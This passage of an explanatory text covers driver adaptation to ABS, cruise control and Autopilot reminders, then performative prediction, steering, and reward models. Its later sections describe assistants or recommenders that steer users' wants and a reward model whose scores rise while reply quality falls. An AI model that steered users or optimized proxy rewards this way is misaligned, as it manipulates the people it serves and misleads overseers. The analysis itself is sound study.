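Some experiments with other drivers also found compensation. Grant and Smiley studied 81 Canadians on a closed course. Those who had been shown how much control ABS gave them drove faster around a curve, accelerated faster and pressed the brake pedal harder than those who had not.

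An earlier report by Smiley and Rochford suggests that hearing about the benefits of ABS is not enough to make people drive faster. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), who later looked for the same effect on public roads, describe the report's design in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. Forty people drove with ABS and 40 with ordinary brakes. All the ABS drivers heard an explanation of its benefits, and half also spent 30 minutes practicing emergency stops. The drivers who had practiced went faster than those with ordinary brakes on both wet and dry surfaces, but those who had only heard the explanation did not go significantly faster.

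*Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* describes a track study in which drivers chose their own speed on a wet surface after practicing with ABS. They drove slightly faster with ABS, enough that their emergency stops were no shorter than with standard brakes, so f was about −1 for stopping distance. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports that Swedish drivers with studded tires took a curve faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger margin against skidding, so they used up only part of the gain from better grip.

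### Ordinary drivers on public roads

Drivers on a closed course face no traffic or police, have no journey to finish, and know they are being studied. Mazzae and colleagues therefore measured drivers who did not know they were being studied. From overpasses at four highway sites in Ohio, they recorded each passing car's speed with a laser gun and its license plate with a video camera. They used registration records and help from the manufacturers to identify which cars had ABS.

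The 4,530 vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 miles per hour, and the 2,934 without it averaged 69.5. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for the site, the age of the car and whether the road was wet. Even if ABS caused the whole difference, driving 0.4 miles per hour faster would lengthen a stop by only about 1%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. ABS shortened stops on wet asphalt by 14%.

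The study covered only divided highways in daylight, and it measured speed but not following distance, the measure on which the Oslo taxis differed. A second experiment did measure following distance. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent people cars fitted with recording equipment for two months, one with ABS and one without. ABS had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. The same measures did detect the expected differences between drivers of different ages, so they were sensitive enough to pick up some differences in driving.

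One reason for the contrast with the taxis may be that many ordinary drivers knew little about their brakes. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS, and 65% of those who drove a car with it had received no instruction on its benefits before using it. In an NHTSA experiment, researchers suddenly moved a foam car into the path of people who thought they were taking part in a study of normal driving. On dry pavement, 69% of them pressed the pedal too lightly to activate ABS or lock ordinary brakes. Someone who brakes that gently may drive with ABS for years without learning what it can do.

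Hedlund's conditions for compensation fit these findings better than a general claim that drivers do or don't compensate. Taxi drivers had noticed the change and had a reason to use it, and the closed-course drivers had felt it for half an hour. The average Ohio driver may have had neither the experience nor the motive. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that ABS was not changing how average drivers behaved, but they allowed that it might be changing the behavior of a minority, such as people who like to drive fast or who drive drunk.

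### Crash records

Researchers estimate the effect of ABS by comparing crashes that the brakes might affect with crashes that they should not affect. NHTSA's first evaluation of ABS in cars, published in 1994, compared fatal crashes involving models that had recently gained the brakes. In the last two model years without ABS, these cars had 431 run-off-road crashes, in which they rolled over or hit a fixed object, and 1,021 collisions with other vehicles on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. In the first two model years with ABS, the numbers were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. The ratio rose by 28%, which is the estimated increase in fatal run-off-road crashes, assuming that ABS had little effect on collisions on dry roads.

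Fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, however, fell by 24%, and those with pedestrians, cyclists, trains or animals fell by 27%. These decreases and the increases in other fatal crashes nearly canceled out. Swedish researchers also found a shift from hitting other vehicles to leaving the road. Australian crash records showed the same pattern with no net change in risk, so the result does not seem to depend on American cars or drivers.

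Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with crashes from 1995 to 2007. They compared cars with and without ABS in the same calendar years and adjusted for airbags, which many models had gained at about the same time as ABS. Without that adjustment, some of the lives saved by airbags would have been counted as an effect of ABS. The table gives their estimates for passenger cars.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, wet or icy roads |
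|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Leaving the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |
| Hitting another vehicle, at fault | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) clearly prevented crashes. Crashes of all severities fell by 6% (margin of error 4% to 8%), and at-fault collisions with other vehicles on wet or icy roads fell by more than a third. But more cars left the road, so ABS did not clearly prevent deaths. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9% (margin of error 3% to 15%), which is unlikely to be chance, and they rose most on the slippery surfaces where ABS activates most often.

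### Compensation, misuse and steering

Compensation is one possible reason for the extra run-off-road crashes, since a driver who trusts the brakes may take a bend faster than before. Or drivers may have misused the brakes. ABS makes a noise and shakes the pedal when it works, and people who did not expect this might lift their foot. Issues in Science and Technology describes a police officer who did so during a high-speed chase, in one of the first accidents involving the system. Others might pump the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes, and so make ABS ineffective.

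From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign to teach people to press the brake pedal and hold it down. The rise in fatal run-off-road crashes had been 28% before then, and Kahane and Dang put it at 9% afterward. They suggest that better understanding of the brakes explains much of the improvement. The smaller increase counts against simple compensation, because drivers learning to exploit the brakes should have done more harm as they gained experience. But the campaign also warned people against following more closely or cornering faster because they had ABS. If it worked, it could have reduced overconfidence as well as misuse.

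Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, sent questionnaires to 80,000 owners of fairly new cars in Britain and analyzed about 21,000 replies, which described 1,684 accidents. After allowing for mileage, road type and the driver's age, sex and experience, they estimated that ABS was associated with 3% fewer accidents, with a margin of error from 12% fewer to 7% more. Among drivers with ABS, those who knew more about it reported fewer accidents.

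Compensation would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since people have to know about a benefit to exploit it. However, the survey measured correct knowledge, and someone who wrongly believes that ABS shortens every stop may score badly and also drive too fast. People who learn how their brakes work may also be more careful in general. Knowledge did not explain all the differences in accident rates. Men up to 55 had 16% fewer accidents with ABS, while women had an estimated 18% more, although the increase for women fell just short of statistical significance. Even the best-informed men over 55 tended to report more accidents with ABS than without it.

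Drinking drivers are another group in which misuse and compensation are hard to separate. Kahane and Dang cite a study by Harless and Hoffer, who found that the early rise in run-off-road crashes was almost entirely among drinking drivers. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers in cars with ABS were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while other drivers were in 11% fewer. By 1996–98 the excess had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer thought that drinking drivers had been especially bad at using the brakes and had then learned. People who drink and drive also tend to take risks, so compensation could explain the excess too, but it less easily explains why the excess disappeared.

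The design of anti-lock brakes may cause some crashes. When a driver without ABS brakes in panic and wrenches the wheel, the front wheels lock and the car slides straight on. ABS keeps the steering working, so the car may go where the driver points it, which can be off the road. On a wet surface, braking uses much of the tires' grip, so even moderate steering can start a slide that ABS can't correct.

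Many light trucks first had ABS on the rear wheels only, which helps prevent spins but does not let the driver steer during hard braking. Adding rear-wheel ABS generally reduced run-off-road crashes, while the later change to four-wheel ABS was followed by more fatal crashes of every run-off-road type. If confidence in the brakes were the main cause of that increase, rear-wheel ABS should have produced some of the same harm. In NHTSA's experiments, drivers facing a sudden obstacle sometimes steered too sharply but seldom left the road as a result, so the experiments do not settle the cause. Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the remaining increase.

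Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a slide, may have made the puzzle less important in practice. An earlier NHTSA evaluation found that adding it to cars with ABS cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36%. Given the 9% increase with ABS alone, the two devices together should reduce these crashes by about 30% compared with having neither (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70).

### One shortfall, several causes

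Compared with the German forecast of 10–15%, the 6% fall in crashes of all severities gives an f between −0.6 and −0.4, and the 1% fall in fatal crashes gives an f of about −0.9. Neither value is precise, because the forecast was for severe crashes in another country. Even an exact f would not show that drivers had compensated.

Suppose ABS is forecast to prevent 100 crashes a year but prevents only 60, so f is −0.4. Drivers might have offset the other 40 by following more closely, or they might have lifted their foot off the brake when the pedal shook. The forecast might have been 40 too high because it relied on tests by experts. Or the brakes might have prevented all 100 crashes but caused 40 new ones, in which cars with ordinary brakes ran into the back of cars that could now stop sooner.

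The last of these seems to have happened to some extent. In police records from five American states, Evans found that on wet roads ABS made a car about 32% less likely to hit the vehicle in front and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This is a response by traffic as a whole, and it can happen without drivers with ABS changing their behavior. Evans and Gerrish also found that on dry roads, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to run into a moving vehicle ahead, which suggests that their drivers followed more closely or drove faster. This evidence is weak because the standard error was 15 percentage points.

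The right remedy depends on the cause. Teaching people to hold the pedal down helps those who misuse the brakes, while a vivid demonstration of how well the brakes work could lead drivers to compensate more, as it seems to have done on the Canadian course. A shortfall caused by rear-end collisions should shrink by itself as more cars get the same brakes. If the forecast was wrong, drivers' behavior doesn't need correcting. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* goes too far when it infers from unchanged insurance claims that drivers had traded away the whole safety benefit of ABS for mobility, because those claims included many low-speed collisions that ABS could not have affected.

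The same caution applies when a company predicts how much users will gain from a new version of its assistant and then measures a smaller gain. Users may have come to rely on the assistant too much or not learned how to use it, or the test behind the prediction may have been too easy. Any of these could produce the same gap, so to find the cause the company has to observe what users do, as the researchers in Munich did.

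### Adaptive cruise control

Unlike anti-lock brakes, which act only in an emergency, driver assistance takes over part of the ordinary work of driving and so gives people time to do something else. Adaptive cruise control, one of the first systems of this kind, holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind a slower vehicle. Early versions did not respond to stationary vehicles, so the driver had to watch for the end of a queue.

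Early studies found that drivers changed their behavior in several ways when they used adaptive cruise control. In *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, people in a simulator drove faster with the system, came closer to the vehicle ahead and braked harder. People with different driving styles responded in much the same way. Vrolix reviews other studies in which drivers were slow to take back control. In Nilsson's simulator study, people using the system had heard about its limits but still hit a stationary queue more often than unaided drivers did. Stanton and colleagues made the system fail, and four of 12 drivers hit the car in front.

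Rudin-Brown and Parker measured attention by asking 18 people on a test track to press the brake whenever the brake lights of the car ahead came on. When using adaptive cruise control, the drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often. The effect was strongest in drivers who scored high on a test of sensation seeking.

Some results were good. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* mentions a road test in which the system gave drivers a substantially larger safety margin than ordinary cruise control or unassisted driving. Most of these studies were too short to show how people behave once they are used to the system, and people may be less careful in a simulator because a crash there hurts nobody.

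### A month with partial automation

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars with these systems for a month each and recorded what the volunteers did. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports the results of two of these trials.

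The first study used a 2017 Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. On the highway, the 29 volunteers ate, groomed themselves, used electronic devices and did other distracting things more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, analyzed the volunteers in groups of 10, 10 and nine. In the first two groups, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were higher in the second two weeks than in the first two. This is the pattern to expect from complacency, in which drivers pay less attention because nothing has gone wrong so far.

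The third group did not follow this pattern. Its members were distracted more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, and the level was about as high at the start of the month as at the end. They had the newest software, including updated attention reminders, and the update may have failed. But the researchers had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best, and Reagan and colleagues suggest that such people may adapt almost at once. The trial can't separate these explanations, because each group had nine or 10 people and both the software and the recruitment changed between groups.

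Comparing the same people with and without the system removes fixed differences between drivers, such as a general liking for texting, but not differences between the occasions when they chose to turn the system on and those when they didn't. For example, someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist to do it. The system would still have made the distraction easier, but some of the distraction might have happened anyway.

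The second trial studied how drivers responded to the reminders. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with the company's Autopilot system. At that time, Autopilot measured attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, Autopilot displayed a message with a flashing blue light. The driver could clear the message by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial. Otherwise the warnings became louder and more visible. In the last stage, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

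The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Drivers learned the system's timing quickly. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, so the share of reminders that escalated fell by about 71%. But during the reminders and in the 10 seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. The longer they had used Autopilot, the sooner they let go of the wheel again after a reminder ended.

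The camera data on looking away come only from these short periods, so they do not show how attentive people were over the whole drive. The fall in escalations is based on 72 events, many of which may have come from a few people. Neither trial was large enough to measure crashes. IIHS notes that longer lapses of attention raise the odds of a crash, which would make several short lapses safer than one long one. But it also notes that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them help little.

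### What a count of escalations would have recorded

If a designer at the car company used the data to judge whether drivers were becoming more attentive, the answer would depend on which measure the designer chose.

| Measure in the Tesla trial | Change over the month | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 64% fewer | Drivers became more attentive |
| Average length of a first reminder | About half a second shorter after the first week | Drivers became more attentive |
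| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 26% more | Drivers became less attentive |
| Looking away, other activities and hands off the wheel around reminders | More | Drivers became less attentive |

A designer who measured attention by counting escalations would have recorded a large improvement. A driver who ignores repeated alarms is probably not watching the road, so a low count may have been good evidence of attention in the first week, before drivers had learned the system's timing. It became worse evidence as they learned to prevent escalations without paying attention.

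The count of first reminders is also an imperfect measure of attention. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Some of the increase could come from drivers who had relaxed their grip rather than stopped watching. The cameras came closer to measuring attention because they recorded where people looked, and looking away did not trigger a warning.

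Autopilot's reminders followed fixed rules during the trial, so only the drivers were learning. A system that also learned from the escalations could make matters worse. If the company tested several reminder timings and kept whichever produced the fewest escalations, it might well choose a regular interval, because drivers can easily learn one. The next round of testing would then start from a reminder that drivers could already satisfy without looking up. Repeated often enough, this process would select the reminders that are easiest to answer, which need not be the ones that keep drivers' eyes on the road.

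This is similar to the strategic behavior of the music listeners who changed how they used the like button, although the drivers wanted to stop an alarm rather than get better songs. In both cases, people learned which of their actions the system responded to. Replacing the steering sensor with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes would make the trick harder, but drivers might then learn how long they can look away before the alarm sounds. The designer would also need a test drivers would gain nothing by gaming, such as occasionally measuring how quickly they notice the brake lights of the car ahead.

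## Models of predictions that change the behavior they predict

When a system retrains on behavior it has changed, users respond anew to each version. Its errors may shrink or grow from one round to the next, and even if they shrink, the system may settle on predictions far from its users' original behavior. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out conditions under which retraining settles, and most later theory builds on their framework.

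*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the problem of predictions that change the behavior they predict to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued that an authoritative forecast of the economy would change what people did and so undermine its own accuracy. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that such a forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both range from 0 to 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal line on which the two are equal. A forecaster who announces the value at that point will be right. The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. In practice, companies retrain their models and hope to arrive at one.

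### A worked example

Suppose a video service predicts how many clips a day its users want and shows them that many. Users originally want 10, and each clip shown raises the average want by 0.5. If the service predicts p,

average want = 10 + 0.5 × p

This is a simple distribution map, a rule that gives the data that would result from each model a company might deploy. Retraining replaces the current model with the one that best fits the latest data, which here is the one that predicts the latest average. The table covers a service that starts by showing nothing, first with a pull of 0.5 and then with a pull of 1.2.

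| Round | Prediction, pull 0.5 | Average want | Prediction, pull 1.2 | Average want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| Later | Approaches 20 | Approaches 20 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

With a pull of 0.5, the distance to 20 halves every round. The stable point is 20 because users shown 20 clips want 20, so retraining leaves the prediction unchanged. In general, the stable point is the number of clips users originally wanted divided by (1 − pull), so a pull of 0.8 would take users to 50 clips and a pull of 0.9 to 100. A study that followed users only until the service first showed them 10 clips would measure a rise from 10 to 15 in the number they want, which is half of the eventual change.

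With a pull of 1.2, each round adds more than the one before. Real users have limited time, so the growth has to stop somewhere. If nobody could want more than 100 clips a day, retraining would reach a stable point at 100, but only because of that limit.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions, each with a number attached.

- Strong convexity (γ): the model's average error is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and a curvature of at least γ everywhere.
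- Smoothness (β): a small change in the data changes the slope of the bowl only a little, by at most β times the size of the change. The slope also changes gradually as the model itself changes.
- Sensitivity (ε): if two models differ by a distance d, the data that follow from deploying them differ by at most ε × d. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance someone would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.

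If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For half the squared error, a common loss function, γ and β both equal 1, so the condition is ε < 1. If the spread of wants stays constant, ε equals the pull, so a pull of 0.5 meets the condition but 1.2 does not.

Retraining converges when it brings any two models closer together. Suppose two copies of the service start by predicting 0 and 30. With a pull of 0.5, their users want 10 and 25. When these become the next predictions, users want 15 and 22.5, so the gap between the copies falls from 30 to 15 to 7.5. In the general proof, two models a distance d apart produce data that differ by at most εd. Because the loss is smooth, its slope then differs by at most βεd. If the loss is a bowl with curvature γ, this moves its lowest point, which is the retrained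 model, by at most βεd/γ. If βε/γ is less than 1, each retraining shrinks the distance between the models, and repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail when any one of the conditions does not hold. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when the outcome responds very weakly to the model. In their example, the model is a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is a tiny multiple of that number, and the loss is the outcome times the model. If the outcome is slightly positive, the best model is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the next best model is 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens because the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, so its minimum is at one end of the range.

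If people's behavior changes abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. If the app forecasts 100%, the road is clear. After retraining on that result, the app forecasts 0%, which causes a jam, and the forecasts keep alternating. The app minimizes its squared error by forecasting 50% every day, even though the road will then always be clear.

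These worst-case conditions guarantee convergence, but a system that breaks them may still converge. The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. With a finite sample, random variation keeps the model moving within a small region around the stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that deploying after every update works well when people respond weakly, while collecting more data before each release converges faster when they respond strongly. A company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor does at its fastest, is therefore better off if its users respond only weakly to each version.

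None of this establishes how strongly people actually respond. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate the applicants' reactions and chose the value of ε themselves.

### Taming a strong pull

A penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge when the pull is otherwise too strong for it to do so. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) divides the outcome into a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a part that grows with the prediction. In the worked example, the first part is the original want of 10. With a pull of 1.2 and a penalty equal to the squared prediction, each new prediction is half of the latest average want, or 5 + 0.6 × p, where p is the previous prediction. Retraining then settles at 12.5.

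Users shown 12.5 clips want 25, so the penalty makes the prediction stable but leaves it at half the true figure. Hardt argues that such predictions still preserve proportions. If users originally wanted twice as much comedy as news and the pull is the same for both, the service ends up predicting twice as much comedy as news.

Retraining changes the proportions between items when their pulls differ. Suppose users originally want 12 minutes of news a day, with no pull, and 10 minutes of celebrity gossip, with a pull of 0.5. Ordinary retraining leaves news at 12 minutes and raises gossip to 20. A company reading the predictions would conclude that its users prefer gossip, although they originally preferred news. Hardt's equations allow for this case. For preference learning, this problem matters more than whether retraining converges, because the predictions now combine how much people originally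 wanted something with how much showing it to them increases demand.

### The stable point and the optimum

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data its own deployment produces, but another model, if deployed instead, might have an even lower error on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model's average loss on the data its own deployment produces its performative risk. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk.

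In the video example, suppose that showing more clips also makes users less alike, so that the variance of their wants is 4 + 0.5 × p. Half the average squared error is then

risk = ½ × [(10 − 0.5p)² + 4 + 0.5p]

The squared term is the gap between the average want and the prediction, and the rest is the spread of wants around the average. At the stable point of 20, the gap is zero and the variance is 14, so the risk is 7. At 19, users want 19.5 on average, which adds a small error, but the variance of their wants is only 13.5. The risk is 6.875, the lowest possible, so 19 is the optimum. It is not stable, because repeated retraining would move the prediction to 19.5, then to 19.75, and on towards 20.

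The optimum can also lie beyond the stable point. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for instance, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which exactly matches the coin's resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin slightly more predictable, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecast.

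Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. This bound is reassuring only if L is small. If wants and predictions in the video example stayed between 0 and 40, L would be 40, and the bound on the gap would be 40, although the actual gap is 1.

Stability is also much easier to confirm than optimality, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains. A company can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and seeing whether retraining changes anything. To check whether the model is optimal, the company needs to know what would have happened with every other model it might have deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data a company collects there never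 give it a reason to change its model.

### Low error and users' interests

At the stable point of 20 clips a day, the average error is zero and retraining changes nothing, but users originally wanted 10. They may have discovered something they enjoy or acquired a habit they regret. The log would be the same in either case, and also if they had wanted 20 from the start. Neither stability nor low error therefore shows that users are better off. Someone has to decide, on grounds other than prediction error, which of a person's changing wants should count.

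The optimum is no better in this respect. The service chooses 19 over 20 because users are easier to predict at 19. If heavier viewing had made users more alike, the same calculation would have put the optimum above 20.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average within whatever groups the forecaster chooses to check, however abruptly people respond to them. The method relies on choosing some forecasts at random. In the traffic example, if an app switched at random between forecasts of 50% and just under 50%, the road would be jammed on about half of the days. But a forecast can pass every check of this kind and still have the highest performative risk of any model.

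Suppose a service promotes a game in proportion to its forecast, so that users play with exactly the probability it predicts. Every forecast then comes true, but a forecast of 50% has the highest possible average squared error, 0.25, because nobody can tell which half will play. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have no error. A service designed only to minimize this error would therefore get either everyone or no one to play, and would have no reason to choose one over the other.

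High error can also accompany a good result. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, those students graduate and the predictions turn out to be wrong. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting such effects, cites work showing that naively updating a model in these settings can make its predictions worse. For example, if a hospital retrained its model on patients it had successfully treated, the model might wrongly classify similar patients as low-risk.

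### Learning and steering

A company can lower its prediction error by learning what people are like or by changing them so they are easier to predict. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call the second approach steering. They write a new model's risk as the sum of its error on the company's existing data and the change in that error once people respond to the model.

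Suppose the video service now predicts 20 and is considering 19. On its present data, predicting 19 has a risk of 7.5, against 7 for the current model, so an ordinary test would reject the change. After deployment, the risk of predicting 19 would fall to 6.875. The whole advantage comes from steering, and the company could discover this advantage only by experimenting on users or modeling their response.

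The second part can also be unexpectedly large. When the service first retrains, it fits a prediction of 10 to users who were shown nothing, and the risk estimated from its data is 2. After deployment, the users want 15 and the risk is 17. The estimate is wrong because it ignores the prediction's effect on users, much like a forecast of the lives seat belts will save that assumes nobody will drive differently.

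How much a company can gain from steering depends on its performative power, which Hardt and colleagues define as the largest average change it could cause in people's data. If the video service now shows 20 clips a day, it could lower the average number people want from 20 to 10 by showing none, so its power is at least 10 clips a day. Hardt and colleagues prove that ordinary training on existing data comes within 4LP of the lowest possible performative risk, where P is the company's power and L again limits how fast the loss can change. A company with little power can therefore do little better by steering people than by learning from existing data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a company to a small seller who has to accept the market price, and a powerful company to a seller who can set it.

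In their simplified market, people alter their own data to get a favorable decision. A monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person, and good alternatives reduce that power. Two companies have no power if they offer identical services and people always pick the better deal. That result depends on people switching freely, which is harder when an assistant stores months of their work and habits.

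Competition may also help users less than it seems to. Hardt and colleagues show that as a market divides among many companies with the same aim, each company's model approaches the whole market's stable point. In the video example, many small services would settle at 20 and one large service at 19. Although no small service can steer anyone by itself, together they still double what people want.

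Researchers can estimate a lower limit on performative power by changing what people see. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged search results, and consistently moving the top result down cut its traffic by as much as 66%. They combine this with assumptions about how much of a website's traffic comes from Google searches that rank it near the top, and calculate that Google could influence about 30% of the visits to a rival shopping-comparison site. The experiment measured clicks within a search, so it is good evidence that ranking changes what people do, but not that it changes what they want.

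### Drift that the model does not cause

In the original framework, only the deployed model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds outside causes of change, such as seasons, new laws or competitors. In each round, a share α of the data comes from a source the model doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the model. This makes the convergence condition easier to meet, raising the limit on ε from γ/β to γ/(β(1 − α)), where α is the smallest share in any round.

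A pull of 1.2 need not lead to runaway growth. Suppose half of the video service's data comes from established users who respond with that pull, and half from newcomers who still want 10 clips. The average number of clips wanted is then 10 + 0.6 × p, where p is the prediction, and retraining settles at a prediction of 25. The newcomers still want 10 clips, while the established users want 40. The average error is zero, but the prediction is wrong by 15 clips for a typical member of either group.

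Outside change also moves the stable point. If the original want rose by 1 clip every round with a pull of 0.5, the stable point would rise by 2 clips per round, and the retrained prediction would eventually be 2 clips below the average want in every round. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra error, compared with always deploying the current stable model, is limited by the starting distance from the stable point plus the total distance that point travels. Retraining on recent data therefore copes with slow outside change but can do badly when the change is fast.

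A company cannot tell from average wants alone whether its service is changing what users want or users are changing for reasons of their own. A rise from 10 to 15 to 17.5 could mean that the service has a pull of 0.5, or that it has no influence. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate the pull, but only if the original want and the pull both stay constant. Estimating the response from data therefore usually takes more than a log of past versions.

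### How far the framework fits reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons, each with a prompt, two replies and a person's choice between them. A new version of an assistant can change all three, because it writes different replies, people learn to ask it different things, and they may judge the same reply differently. The distribution map covers all these changes without distinguishing between them.

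Even the change in an assistant's replies causes problems for a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies a reward model trained on people's ratings of an early assistant. As training changes the assistant, its replies become less like the ones people rated. The reward model's scores keep rising while the replies' quality, as people would judge it, stays level or falls. Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more ratings of the early assistant's replies does not generally solve the problem.

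One remedy is to give more weight to old comparisons whose replies resemble what the current assistant writes. If the current assistant is three times as likely as the early version to produce one reply in a pair, and equally likely to produce the other, that comparison counts three times as much. Retraining the reward model with these weights improved results on a summarization task and a chatbot task without any new ratings.

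The calculation works only if the probabilities of each prompt and each human choice have stayed the same, because only then do they cancel out of the weights. If users have come to like brisk reports that they used to reject, the old comparisons still record rejections, and reweighting them doesn't change that. Ackermann and colleagues therefore correct for changes in the assistant's writing but not for changes in its users.

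The convergence theorem fits reward models less well than the general framework does. It requires the error to be convex in the model's parameters, but reward models are neural networks, whose error is not convex. Also, under the standard comparison formula, adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so no single set of scores is best. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses part of the problem by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this removes the need for the error to be convex in the parameters. This approach suits an assistant, because users respond to what it writes and never see its parameters.

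Unlike the video service's predictor, a reward model produces scores that the company trains an assistant to raise, rather than scores it shows people, so a small error in them can have a large effect on the replies. The framework can handle other goals, but *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that standard versions fix the loss in advance, and that trying a different one means retraining from scratch. A company that later decided it had rewarded the wrong thing could not simply reuse the optimum it had found.

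Perhaps the most important mismatch is that people in the basic framework have no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, they respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The toy model of attention span described earlier doesn't fit this assumption, because each video affects how the viewer responds to the next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also mention that the framework does not capture the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people changes the categories themselves.

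Some extensions allow for memory. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a recommender that assumes its users' tastes are fixed, although they shift towards whatever it shows them. Under some conditions, the recommender still learns what the population likes. But the more it favors items that already seem popular over trying new ones, the more it can polarize users' tastes.

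A company could check whether memory matters by bringing back January's assistant in June for a random group of users. If neither memory nor outside changes affected their ratings, the ratings would return to January's level. If other things had changed since January, the company could also give the old version to new users and compare their ratings with those of people who had used its successors for six months.

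## Models of assistants that can change what users want

An assistant that works with the same person for months can change what that person wants, and it may then win approval by satisfying the new wants. A model of this process must represent changing wants and include memory, which the basic theory of performative prediction leaves out.

### From fixed wants to changing ones

The standard model of a system that makes a series of choices is the Markov decision process. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is the robot's position and which rooms are dirty, and the actions are moving and cleaning. A transition rule gives the chance of each next state after each action. A reward function scores the result, say with one point for each room cleaned. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the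 horizon (H).

The reward function in this model never changes, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that the system cannot change those wants.

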